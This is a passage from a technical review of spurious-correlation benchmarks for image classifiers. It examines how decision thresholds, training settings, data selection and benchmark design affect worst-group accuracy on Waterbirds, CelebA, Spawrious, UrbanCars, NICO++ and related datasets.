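Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, tested the effect of the threshold on real networks. They multiplied the predicted score for each class by a fixed factor and took the class with the largest result. With two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold. They chose the factors on validation images with group labels and left the networks unchanged. These are the worst-group accuracies:

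| Training method | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.3% | 81.6% | 34.5% | 82.8% |
| Class reweighting | 76.1% | 79.4% | 70.6% | 82.7% |
| Just Train Twice | – | – | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| Group reweighting | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.0% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 89.7% |

On CelebA, the new threshold closed about 90% of the original gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Just Train Twice had scored 41 points higher than ordinary training, and that advantage disappeared once both had a suitable threshold. The low score on CelebA was therefore mostly due to a threshold that favored the larger class. CelebA has 5.7 dark-haired people for every blond one, according to LaBonte and colleagues, while Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird.

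On Waterbirds, the new threshold closed less than half of the gap. This may be because, as with the invented classifier, lowering the threshold corrects some errors on waterbirds on land but adds errors on landbirds on water, so a single threshold cannot correct both.

In the example, using separate thresholds for the two backgrounds, +1 on water and −1 on land, cancels the background term exactly and gives 98% accuracy in every group. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar corrected trained networks with thresholds that depended on an attribute such as the background, and found the results competitive with those of changing the training. The correction removes the background's influence from the final answers but leaves the network's features and scores unchanged. It also requires knowing the background of every new picture.

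Seo and Han developed a version that does not need this information. They grouped the validation images into 20 clusters by their features, chose separate factors for each cluster, and assigned each test image to a cluster. With ordinary training, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13 points, to 89.3%. If the clusters partly separate land from water, the separate factors would cancel some of the background's effect. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence against reliance on the background than the improvement from one factor per class.

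### Too few images, or the wrong ones

A group can also score badly because the training set contains too few examples of it. In *Mind the Tail* (October 2026), Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues looked for ways to choose a small training set from a larger one, and trained a ResNet-50 on the chosen images. Worst-group accuracy was 80.1% with all of the Waterbirds training data and 52.3% with a random tenth of it, about 480 images.

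Birds on unusual backgrounds made up 5.0% of the full set and 4.0% of the random tenth, so the correlation was about the same in both. A loss of 28 points can therefore come from having less data. It is still unclear whether the network became worse at recognizing birds or came to rely on the background because that rule takes less data to learn, as Kasetty and colleagues' compression theory predicts.

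Zhang and colleagues' selection method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an image's features down into recurring visual patterns such as a beak, a branch or a type of background. The method favors images with patterns that are still rare in the chosen set, provided that similar images share them. It selected a tenth of Waterbirds, in which 18.8% of the birds were on unusual backgrounds. To test whether this share explained the result, the researchers built three other sets with the same number of images from each of the four groups as the selected set. The last column of the table gives the share of birds that the network classified correctly on all four replacement backgrounds.

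| Training images | Birds on unusual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy | Correct on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Often forgotten during training | 5.0% | 31.6% | 32.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' selection | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |
| Random, same group sizes | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Difficult, same group sizes | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Easy, same group sizes | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |

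Matching the group sizes raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%. Choosing difficult images while keeping those sizes lowered it to 52.2%. With 642 test birds in the smaller groups, both differences are about four times their standard error, so the choice of test birds is unlikely to explain them. However, the results are averages over only three training runs, and each small set has about 90 birds on unusual backgrounds. The further 4.9 points from Zhang and colleagues' own selection are less certain.

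The choice of images within a group can therefore matter as much as the group's size. A small network may learn less from difficult images because the bird is partly hidden or looks unlike others of its class. Some of these images may also be the mislabeled landbirds described earlier, which are in the test set too and lower the score there.

### Ordinary training from 6.7% to 85.5%

Researchers often describe a result from ordinary training as if it were a fixed property of the method. The table collects such results for ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds. The setup differs most in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), which fitted a new last layer to the frozen features of an ordinarily trained network. It also measured accuracy on a pooled evaluation set.

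| Source | Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One pass through the data | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Very strong weight penalty (1.0) | 21.3% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Weight penalty of 0.01, random crops and flips | 24.1% |
| Octadion and colleagues | New last layer on frozen features | 51.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard settings, 300 passes | 60.0% |
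| Kirichenko and colleagues | Weight penalty of 0.01, no crops or flips | 66.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Baseline in the original paper | 72.6% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Weight penalty of 0.001, random crops and flips | 74.9% |
| Seo and Han | Baseline before rescaling | 76.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full training set | 80.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Best of 50 combinations of settings | 85.5% |

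A single setting can account for much of this range. When Kirichenko and colleagues used random crops and flips, a tenfold increase in the weight penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%, while average accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 94.4%. Without crops and flips, the same increase lowered worst-group accuracy by 7 points.

The score may still measure reliance on the background despite this spread, because different settings produce different networks, and some may rely on the background more than others. If the worst group for the network that scored 24.1% was waterbirds on land, the network must have classified at least 78.6% of the waterbirds on water correctly to reach its average, so the background had a very large effect on its answers. However, the spread shows that researchers cannot attribute a low score to ordinary training in general, or to the 95% correlation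 alone, without reporting how they tuned the network.

Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings using the group labels in the balanced validation set, so even the best result in the table depends on those labels.

### Changing the background behind the same bird

The most direct test of whether a network relies on the background is to keep the bird and replace the background. If the prediction changes, the background caused the change, because nothing else in the picture is different. Zhang and colleagues tested each bird on four backgrounds and counted how often the network classified it correctly on all four.

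Two of their networks had almost the same worst-group accuracy but very different results on this test. The network trained on random images scored 52.3% on its worst group and classified 57.6% of the birds correctly on all four backgrounds. For the network trained on difficult images with matched group sizes, the corresponding figures were 52.2% and 73.7%. Someone who saw only the worst-group accuracies would have judged the two networks equally robust.

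The difference may arise because the network trained on random images did badly on both minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, while the other network did badly mainly on one. If the invented classifier gets a waterbird right on land, it also gets it right on water, and if it gets a landbird right on water, it also gets it right on land. The share of birds it gets right on both backgrounds is therefore an average of its accuracies on the two minority groups, with more weight on landbirds if they are more common. Worst-group accuracy is only the lower of those two accuracies.

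The number of birds a classifier gets right on every background depends both on how well it recognizes birds and on how much it relies on the background. In a set with the usual test proportions, a program that always answers "landbird" would be right on every background for 77.8% of the birds without using the picture. Counting how many answers change with the background would correctly show that this program ignores it.

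How often a background swap changes the classifier's answer also depends on the threshold. In the invented classifier with a background term, a swap changes the answer for 48% of waterbirds and 2% of landbirds when the threshold is 1, but for 16% of each when it is 0. The swap changes the underlying score by 2 in both cases. A careful swap test would therefore report how far the network's scores move as well as how often its answers change. Its results would still apply only to the kinds of background tested, and cutting and pasting could introduce flaws.

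### Removing the bird or the scenery

The networks that scored about 94% in Kirichenko and colleagues' foreground-only test can classify birds without scenery, but the test does not show that they ignore scenery when it is present.

An empty area may not be neutral either. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of their stacked images, whose top half shows a zero or a one. If they make that half black, the network may treat it as a one, because a one has fewer white pixels than a zero. Similarly, a uniform gray behind a bird could look more like an overcast lake than a forest.

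Background-only images test whether the background alone is enough to produce a label. A network that labels an empty lake "waterbird" might still correctly classify a clearly visible sparrow in front of the same lake.

Comparing these scores with the score for the full picture is more informative. In the network whose scores were roughly additive, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for the full picture correlated more strongly with the bird's score than with the background's. A network can have this property and still have a low worst-group accuracy. In the invented classifier, when the classes and backgrounds are equally common, the full score has a correlation of 0.91 with the bird score and 0.41 with the background term. These correlations don't depend on the threshold, and at one threshold the classifier mislabels half of the waterbirds on land.

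### Information a network holds and information it uses

A new last layer can also test what information a network's features contain, a method called *decoding*. If the new layer can tell land from water, the features contain information about the background, but the network's own last layer could still give that information a weight of zero. Likewise, decoding the bird from the features does not show that the original network used the bird.

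Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the classifier is fitted. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, can find very different linear classifiers on the same kind of features, some with higher worst-group accuracy. Two classifiers can therefore use identical information differently.

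Examining the weights of a classifier's last layer comes closer to measuring which features it uses. Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024) did this in *WASP* with CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. They started each class's weights at CLIP's representation of the class name and trained them in the ordinary way. They then compared the trained weights with CLIP's representations of various phrases, such as names for types of scenery. A phrase that matches one class's weights much better than another's, and does not describe the class itself, may name a spurious feature.

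This method needs no pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds, so it can work even when every training and validation image shows birds on their usual backgrounds. It also separates correlations in the data from those a model has learned, which can differ if the class is easier to learn than the background. But a large weight shows only that the last layer would respond to a feature, not how often real pictures activate that feature strongly enough to change an answer. The text for "forest" also may not match the visual feature exactly.

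Păduraru and colleagues also report that CLIP, without any training on Waterbirds, had a worst-group accuracy of 35.2%. Adding the detected phrases to the class descriptions raised it to 50.3%. Because CLIP had not trained on Waterbirds, the 95% correlation in that training set cannot explain the low score. CLIP may have learned a similar correlation from the web, or the words "waterbird" and "landbird" may describe the classes poorly.

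Attribution maps highlight the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced a classifier's answer. Zhang and colleagues used them to study pictures that include a human hand in NABirds, a set of bird photographs. Only 160 of the 23,929 training images strongly showed this pattern. A random tenth of the data contained 20 of them, while their selection contained 60, from more species. On test pictures with hands, a network trained on the random tenth was 28.6% accurate and one trained on their selection was 51.4% accurate. The maps suggested that the second network relied more on the bird.

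The maps and the accuracies fit the same explanation, but neither shows how the classifier would answer if the hand were removed. A map that highlights the bird can also be misleading. If a gull contributes +2 to the score and a forest −1, the gull has the larger influence, but the forest can still bring the total below the threshold. Removing the hand or the forest from the picture would show whether the classifier's answer for that image depends on it.

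Researchers can also switch off the features inside the network that respond to the background and measure how the answers change. This is a more direct test than decoding of whether the network uses the background, because it changes the computation that produces the answer. In the invented classifier, it means deleting the background term, which raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 84% if the threshold stays at 1 and from 84% to 98% if it is 0. The shortcut is harder to isolate in real networks. Switching off one of the mixed features that Le and colleagues found in the skin-lesion network would remove useful information along with the shortcut, and researchers could not tell from a fall in accuracy which loss caused it.

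### Worst-group coverage

A November 2026 study shows how much one shared threshold can distort a different measure of performance. Octadion and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, in which a classifier returns a set of labels meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The procedure measures how poorly the correct label fits each image in a calibration set and picks a cutoff that 90% of those images meet. For a new image, it returns every label that meets the cutoff.

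In one of their Waterbirds settings, the sets contained the correct label for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration images, so it had little influence on the shared cutoff. Octadion and colleagues express the shortfall exactly. If π is the worst group's share of the calibration set and *F* is the fraction of a group that meets the cutoff, then

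$$0.90 - F_{\text{worst}} = (1-\pi)\,\big(F_{\text{others}} - F_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

If one group makes up 2.5% of the examples and has a coverage of 51%, the other groups need an average coverage of only 91% for overall coverage to reach 90%.

Giving each group its own cutoff, without retraining the model, raised worst-group coverage by up to 34.5 points. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by as much as 35.8 points when the groups shared a cutoff, but by no more than 2.4 points when each had its own. A large difference between groups can therefore depend on how the cutoffs are set after training.

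High coverage is easier to achieve than high accuracy, however. In a task with two classes, a set containing both labels is always correct but gives the user no information. Separate cutoffs can raise coverage by returning more such sets, without making the classifier any better at recognizing waterbirds on land. Specialized training still seemed to help. With separate cutoffs, the best specialized training method gave the worst group smaller sets than ordinary training did in five of the six settings where the comparison was possible. Octadion and colleagues describe this as a tendency because the evidence in each setting was weak.

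### When using the background is a mistake

Even a perfect measure of how much a classifier relies on the background would not show whether that reliance is a fault. Birdwatchers use habitat to identify birds, and a classifier that ignored it would discard real evidence. Păduraru and colleagues accept that forests are well correlated with landbirds, but they still want to prevent a model from using them, because a forest is not part of what defines a landbird. That makes sense if the goal is to recognize the bird itself. But if the goal is to label as many pictures as possible correctly, whether the model should use the background depends on where the pictures come from.

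To see how, suppose one classifier combines the invented bird score with the background in the best way for the Waterbirds training set, and another makes the best use of the bird score and the class frequencies alone. The table gives their average accuracy when the link between bird and background changes but the class frequencies do not.

| Birds on their usual background | With background | Without background |
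|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 98.1% |

Using the background helps a classifier when more than about 80% of the birds appear against the background usual for their type in the training data, and hurts it when fewer do. A classifier might reasonably use the background for photographs from the same lakes and forests as the training data, but it should not for birds in zoos.

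*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model can sometimes benefit from both stable and unstable features. Its method first assigns provisional labels to pictures from the new setting, using features whose link to the label is stable. It then uses those labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the label there. For example, if most of the birds labelled as waterbirds by their appearance in a new collection are on land, the model could learn to treat land as evidence for "waterbird". The method assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent within each class, and it needs enough pictures from the new setting.

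*The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) found that researchers use the word "spurious" in several senses. Some apply it to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, and others to those that fail on new data, that a person would not use, or that cause harm. The correlation between habitat and bird type fails on the Waterbirds test set, but habitat is relevant to identifying birds and people do use it. Researchers can therefore agree about what a network does and still disagree about whether the background is spurious. Stating how the data are expected to change would be more informative than calling the background spurious.

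### A defense of the benchmark

Defenders of Waterbirds can reply that worst-group accuracy has always measured more than reliance on the background. Sagawa and colleagues concluded from the low scores that the networks were brittle when the proportions of the groups change. That conclusion holds whatever caused the low scores, because a model's accuracy on any mixture of the groups is at least as high as its worst-group accuracy.

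A user who does not know how often waterbirds will appear on land can rely on worst-group accuracy as a minimum for overall accuracy, apart from sampling error. For that user, a badly placed decision threshold matters as much as a learned shortcut. Correcting the threshold usually takes labeled examples from the rare groups, which many users do not have.

Waterbirds can reveal more about a classifier's reliance on the background than worst-group accuracy alone does. If papers published all four group accuracies, readers could compare each method's accuracy on the two backgrounds within each class, without extra experiments. Researchers could also use the bird masks to place each test bird on both backgrounds and measure how much the network's scores change.

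The guarantee for mixtures covers only these four groups, though. A network with high worst-group accuracy on lakes, oceans and two kinds of forest could still misclassify a gull in a parking lot.

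## Later benchmarks and whether their rankings agree

Waterbirds has two classes and one spurious feature, the background, which is one of two kinds. Every combination of class and background in its test set also occurs in training. Later benchmarks changed each of these conditions. Training methods also rank in a different order on some of these benchmarks, so the method that does best on Waterbirds may be a poor choice for other data.

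### Generated dogs

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, instead of pasting objects onto scenes. Their prompts described a dog's breed, fur, pose, location and time of day. A second program captioned each image, and they discarded images whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images of four breeds in six kinds of place. Balancing the classes can raise scores on other benchmarks but not on this one, because all breeds are equally common.

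In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own usual background. In the easiest of these, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in the other are in a desert. The remaining dogs of every breed are on a beach. In the test set, all bulldogs are on dirt, the usual background of Labradors, and all Labradors are in the desert. None of the test set's combinations of breed and background occurs in training, so a method has no minority group to give extra weight.

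In the many-to-many versions, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. In the hardest version, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches or snow and Labradors and corgis on mountains or in deserts, and the test images swap the two pairs' backgrounds. Because the background only narrows the choice to two breeds, a network must learn something about dogs to fit the training data, but it could do so by learning only to tell a bulldog from a dachshund and a Labrador from a corgi.

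With a ResNet-50, ordinary training averaged 70.2% over the six versions, compared with 98% to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. Random guessing would give 25%. CORAL, which makes the features of the training environments statistically similar, averaged 77.5%, group DRO 72.6% and invariant risk minimization 71.9%. Group DRO had only the two environments to use as groups, and no mixture of those two reverses the correlation.

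The mistakes are better evidence of reliance on the background than the scores are. In the hardest one-to-one version, the most common mistake was labeling a dachshund as a Labrador. The test dachshunds were on snow, where Labradors had usually appeared in the training images. If snow only made dogs harder to recognize, we would not expect the network to choose Labrador over other wrong breeds.

Even on this one benchmark, the ranking depends on the network. MMD-AAE, another method that aligns features across environments, was the best of six methods with a ResNet-18 (71.9%), but with the larger ResNet-50 it tied with ordinary training for last place. The difficulty levels are also unreliable, since ordinary training with a ResNet-50 scored higher on the "hard" many-to-many version (58.7%) than on the "medium" one (53.1%).

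### Two shortcuts at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to study networks that can use two shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car in front of a street or a country road, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25%, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

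The researchers first measure accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training data. They then report how far accuracy falls below that figure when only the background is unusual (the background gap), when only the object is (the object gap), and when both are (the combined gap). The table gives some of their results, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Accuracy with training shares | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
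|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
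| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

When group DRO had labels for only the background, the background gap shrank and the object gap more than doubled. When it had labels for only the object, the object gap shrank and the background gap grew. Li, Evtimov and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole and conclude that suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on the other.

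But the gaps could widen without any such increase. Suppose the car adds 1 to the score for the correct class, and the background and the object each add 2 when they match the car and subtract 2 when they don't. When only the object doesn't match, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the network is right. If training removes the background's influence, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the network is wrong. The object's influence hasn't changed, but the background no longer offsets it.

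The results for group subsampling fit this explanation. A network that ignored the background would be equally accurate on cars with an unusual object whether or not the background was also unusual, so its object gap and combined gap would be equal. When group subsampling used background labels, these gaps were 36.4 and 35.8 points, so the method seems to have removed the background's influence almost completely. Reliance on the object may also have grown, but measuring that would require changing only the object and recording how much the score changes.

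The combined gap of 69.2 points for ordinary training is not a sign that the network gave the two cues more weight than the training data justified. When both cues are misleading, an ideal classifier needs evidence from the car stronger than 361 to 1 (19 times 19) to get the right answer. When the cues contradict each other, they cancel out and leave only the car, and ordinary training was about 84% accurate in that case. On the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for Waterbirds, an ideal classifier that recognized cars this well would be right about 3% of the time when both cues were misleading. The real network was right 28.4% of the time.

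A small gap can also make a weak classifier look good. Group subsampling with both labels has a combined gap of only 6.3 points, but it keeps just 1% of the training images and is 64.8% accurate when both cues are unusual. Group DRO has a larger gap but is 75.2% accurate in that case.

The results for Just Train Twice show a more basic difficulty for methods without shortcut labels, because one additional training pass for the first network changed which gap the method reduced. After one pass, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in about 61%. After two passes, both figures were near 71%. The images it misclassified after one pass were therefore mostly cars with unusual backgrounds, while those after two passes included more cars with unusual objects.

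The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points with 96.7% accuracy. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds, and another classifier sets the weight of each layer. It does not need labels for individual images, but its user must already know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them. The researchers found similar but much smaller trade-offs on ImageNet. For example, altering the texture of training images increased a measure of reliance on the background from 5.2 to 5.7 points.

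### Photographs sorted by context

MetaShift and NICO++ use natural photographs, so they avoid the artifacts of pasted and generated images. MetaShift is a method for building datasets from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labeled objects. In the usual version, a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and the cats are more often indoors and the dogs more often outdoors. NICO++ has 60 classes of animals, plants and objects in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water.

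Lynch and colleagues object that such collections do not build in an explicit spurious correlation. The versions that Yang and colleagues prepared in 2023 do contain one, but it is weak. The association between class and attribute (Cramér's V, on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.87 in Waterbirds, 0.41 in MetaShift and 0.20 in NICO++. The smallest group in MetaShift makes up 8.6% of the training images, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% on MetaShift, and the best of the other methods reached 85.9%. If the smallest group makes up the same share of the 874 test images, it contains about 75, and the difference between the two accuracies is two or three photographs.

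NICO++ has a more serious measurement problem because its test groups are small. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each combination of class and context, and removed combinations with fewer than 75 images from training. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy among about 360 groups. Some groups must have fewer than 50 images, because 360 groups of 50 would make 18,000 and the test set has 17,483. One method scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images. Even with 50, a score near 38% would have a standard error of about 7 points.

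### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on these datasets and nine others, including text, medical notes and chest X-rays. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the best combination three times. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models.

When no group labels were available for training or validation, ordinary training had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9% over the twelve datasets. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer, reached 66.2%. Classifier retraining (CRT), a similar method that balances only the classes, reached 66.1%. *Just Train Twice* was barely better than ordinary training (60.1%), and *Learning from Failure* was worse (52.9%).

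The gains depended on the kind of shift. Balancing the data for the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was spurious correlation, and by 11.9 points where it was class imbalance. It made no difference where some attributes were rare in training, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test attributes were missing from training. Balancing the data for the earlier layers helped only where attributes were rare, and the gain was 1.1 points. A method's success on Waterbirds is therefore little reason to expect it to work on unfamiliar backgrounds.

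In the same comparison, accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires no background labels, partly replaced group labels in tuning. When Yang and colleagues stopped training at the highest worst-class accuracy, they lost an average of 2.4 points compared with the best possible stopping point. When they stopped at the highest average accuracy, they lost 10.2 points. On Waterbirds the losses were 0.8 and 7.2 points. The balanced Waterbirds validation set makes worst-class accuracy more informative. If the set were as skewed as the training data, accuracy on waterbirds would mostly measure accuracy on waterbirds on water.

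Raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct. When group labels were available on CelebA, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.4%, but the lowest precision for any class fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. A larger share of the people the network labeled blond were therefore not blond.

### Conflicting rankings

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used these published scores to check whether the benchmarks agree. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA and negatively with scores on NICO++. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

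That reversal depends on which labels the methods could use. It appeared when the methods had group labels for training and validation, and Yang and colleagues chose settings by their test results. DFR then scored 91.0% on Waterbirds and 23.7% on NICO++. In the comparison without group labels, DFR was the best method on both datasets, scoring 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

DFR's failure on NICO++ was real, since its average accuracy also fell, from 84.5% to 75.6%. A likely cause is too little data. DFR refits the last layer on validation images, and NICO++ has only about 145 of these per class, compared with about 1,040 training images. On Waterbirds, which has two classes, a few hundred images are enough. The difference between DFR's results on the two benchmarks has more to do with the number of classes than with how strongly networks rely on the background.

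The order of the other methods on NICO++ is much less certain. Their scores have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score based on 50 images. When Bell and colleagues reran the methods, choosing settings on validation data, the best on NICO++ was focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples. Focal loss had tied for fifteenth of 19 in Yang and colleagues' results. On Waterbirds, the best method changed from DFR to LISA, which trains on blends of images from different groups. Part of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore come from results that are hard to reproduce on either one.

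Delzer and Bender's 2026 results for group DRO were similarly inconsistent from one small dataset to another.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. First, a model trained in the ordinary way should do much worse on some groups than on others. Second, different methods should reach different worst-group accuracies. Third, the benchmark should agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that don't. They measured the first requirement by the standard deviation across groups and the second by the standard deviation across methods.

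For the third, they needed a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well the two explain the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P\big(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},\, M_{RW}\big)}{P\big(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},\, M_{ERM}\big)}$$

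Here *X* and *Y* are the worst group's images and labels, $M_{RW}$ is the reweighted model and $M_{ERM}$ is the ordinary one. A high *K* means that reweighting helps the worst group considerably, which Bell and colleagues interpret as difficulty caused by the spurious correlation. The size of *K* suggests that it is an average per image. In that case, *K* would be 1.32 if the ordinary model gave the correct label a probability of 20% and the reweighted model gave it 75%.

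They then tested 22 methods, by their count, on eight existing image and text benchmarks and built two new ones. Citybirds is a clone of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants uses pictures from Europe and Asia, and its attribute is the region, which networks can hardly detect. For each benchmark, they plotted its agreement with the others (the correlation of the methods' scores) against the difference in *K*. The slope in the table is how much the correlation falls per unit of difference, so a higher value is better. The table also includes the colored digits.

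| Benchmark | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement slope | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| CivilComments (text) | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Colored digits | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
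| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

Waterbirds does well on all three tests: ordinary training fails on it, methods get different scores, and it ties with its clone for the highest slope. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants pass the first two tests and fail the third. ImageNetBG, which Yang and colleagues adapted from ImageNet-9, an existing test of backgrounds, fails all three.

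The adaptation explains much of that failure. ImageNetBG has no background labels, so methods that use groups can only use its nine classes as the groups. The classes are equally common, so reweighting them changes nothing, and Yang and colleagues report identical scores for class reweighting and ordinary training. The original dataset could still be a good test of whether a network uses the background.

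### What *K* measures

*K* passed several checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA and when they hid the birds behind noise, and it fell when they put noise over the backgrounds. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97.

Differences in *K* between datasets are harder to interpret, because group reweighting also corrects for class imbalance. The next table lists *K* alongside Yang and colleagues' measurements for the six image benchmarks that both studies cover. Class imbalance is the difference between the shares of the largest and smallest classes.

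| Benchmark | Association of class and attribute | Class imbalance | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| MetaShift | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| ImageNetBG | – | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| NICO++ | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.47 |

*K* closely follows the class imbalance but barely follows the association between attribute and label. The clearest case is CheXpert, whose *K* is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds even though its attributes, the patient's race and gender, have almost no association with the label. The rarity of one class more plausibly explains the high value. Imbalance does not always produce a high *K*, since Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds and a *K* of only 0.22. But that task is easy, and a network with strong evidence from the object gains little by favoring the larger class.

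The test of agreement is also partly circular. Two benchmarks have a similar *K* if reweighting helps their worst groups by a similar amount. Several of the 22 methods are forms of reweighting or balanced sampling, so they should rank similarly on both benchmarks. The check with group DRO doesn't remove this problem, because group DRO also gives more weight to groups that do badly.

There are few benchmarks, so each slope depends on a handful of points. Citybirds, the Waterbirds clone, makes this worse for Waterbirds. It comes from the same program, has the same group sizes, and probably shares the mislabeled species. The two datasets also have the same *K*, so their agreement, which is expected to be high, is plotted at one end, where a single point has a large effect on the slope. Recomputing the slopes without Citybirds would show how well Waterbirds agrees with independent datasets.

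The conclusion about MultiNLI is even weaker, because its slope comes mostly from comparisons with image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues note that *K* values from image and language models are not comparable, and they leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for that reason.

*K* also requires group labels, and it became less informative when the researchers corrupted them. Someone who suspects an unknown shortcut cannot calculate it.

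### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its *K*, find the benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. One was Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from different regions of the world. They compared this approach with using the method that had the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over the valid ones (balanced sampling of the groups). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

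| New dataset | Best over all benchmarks | Best over valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Colored digits | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
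| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

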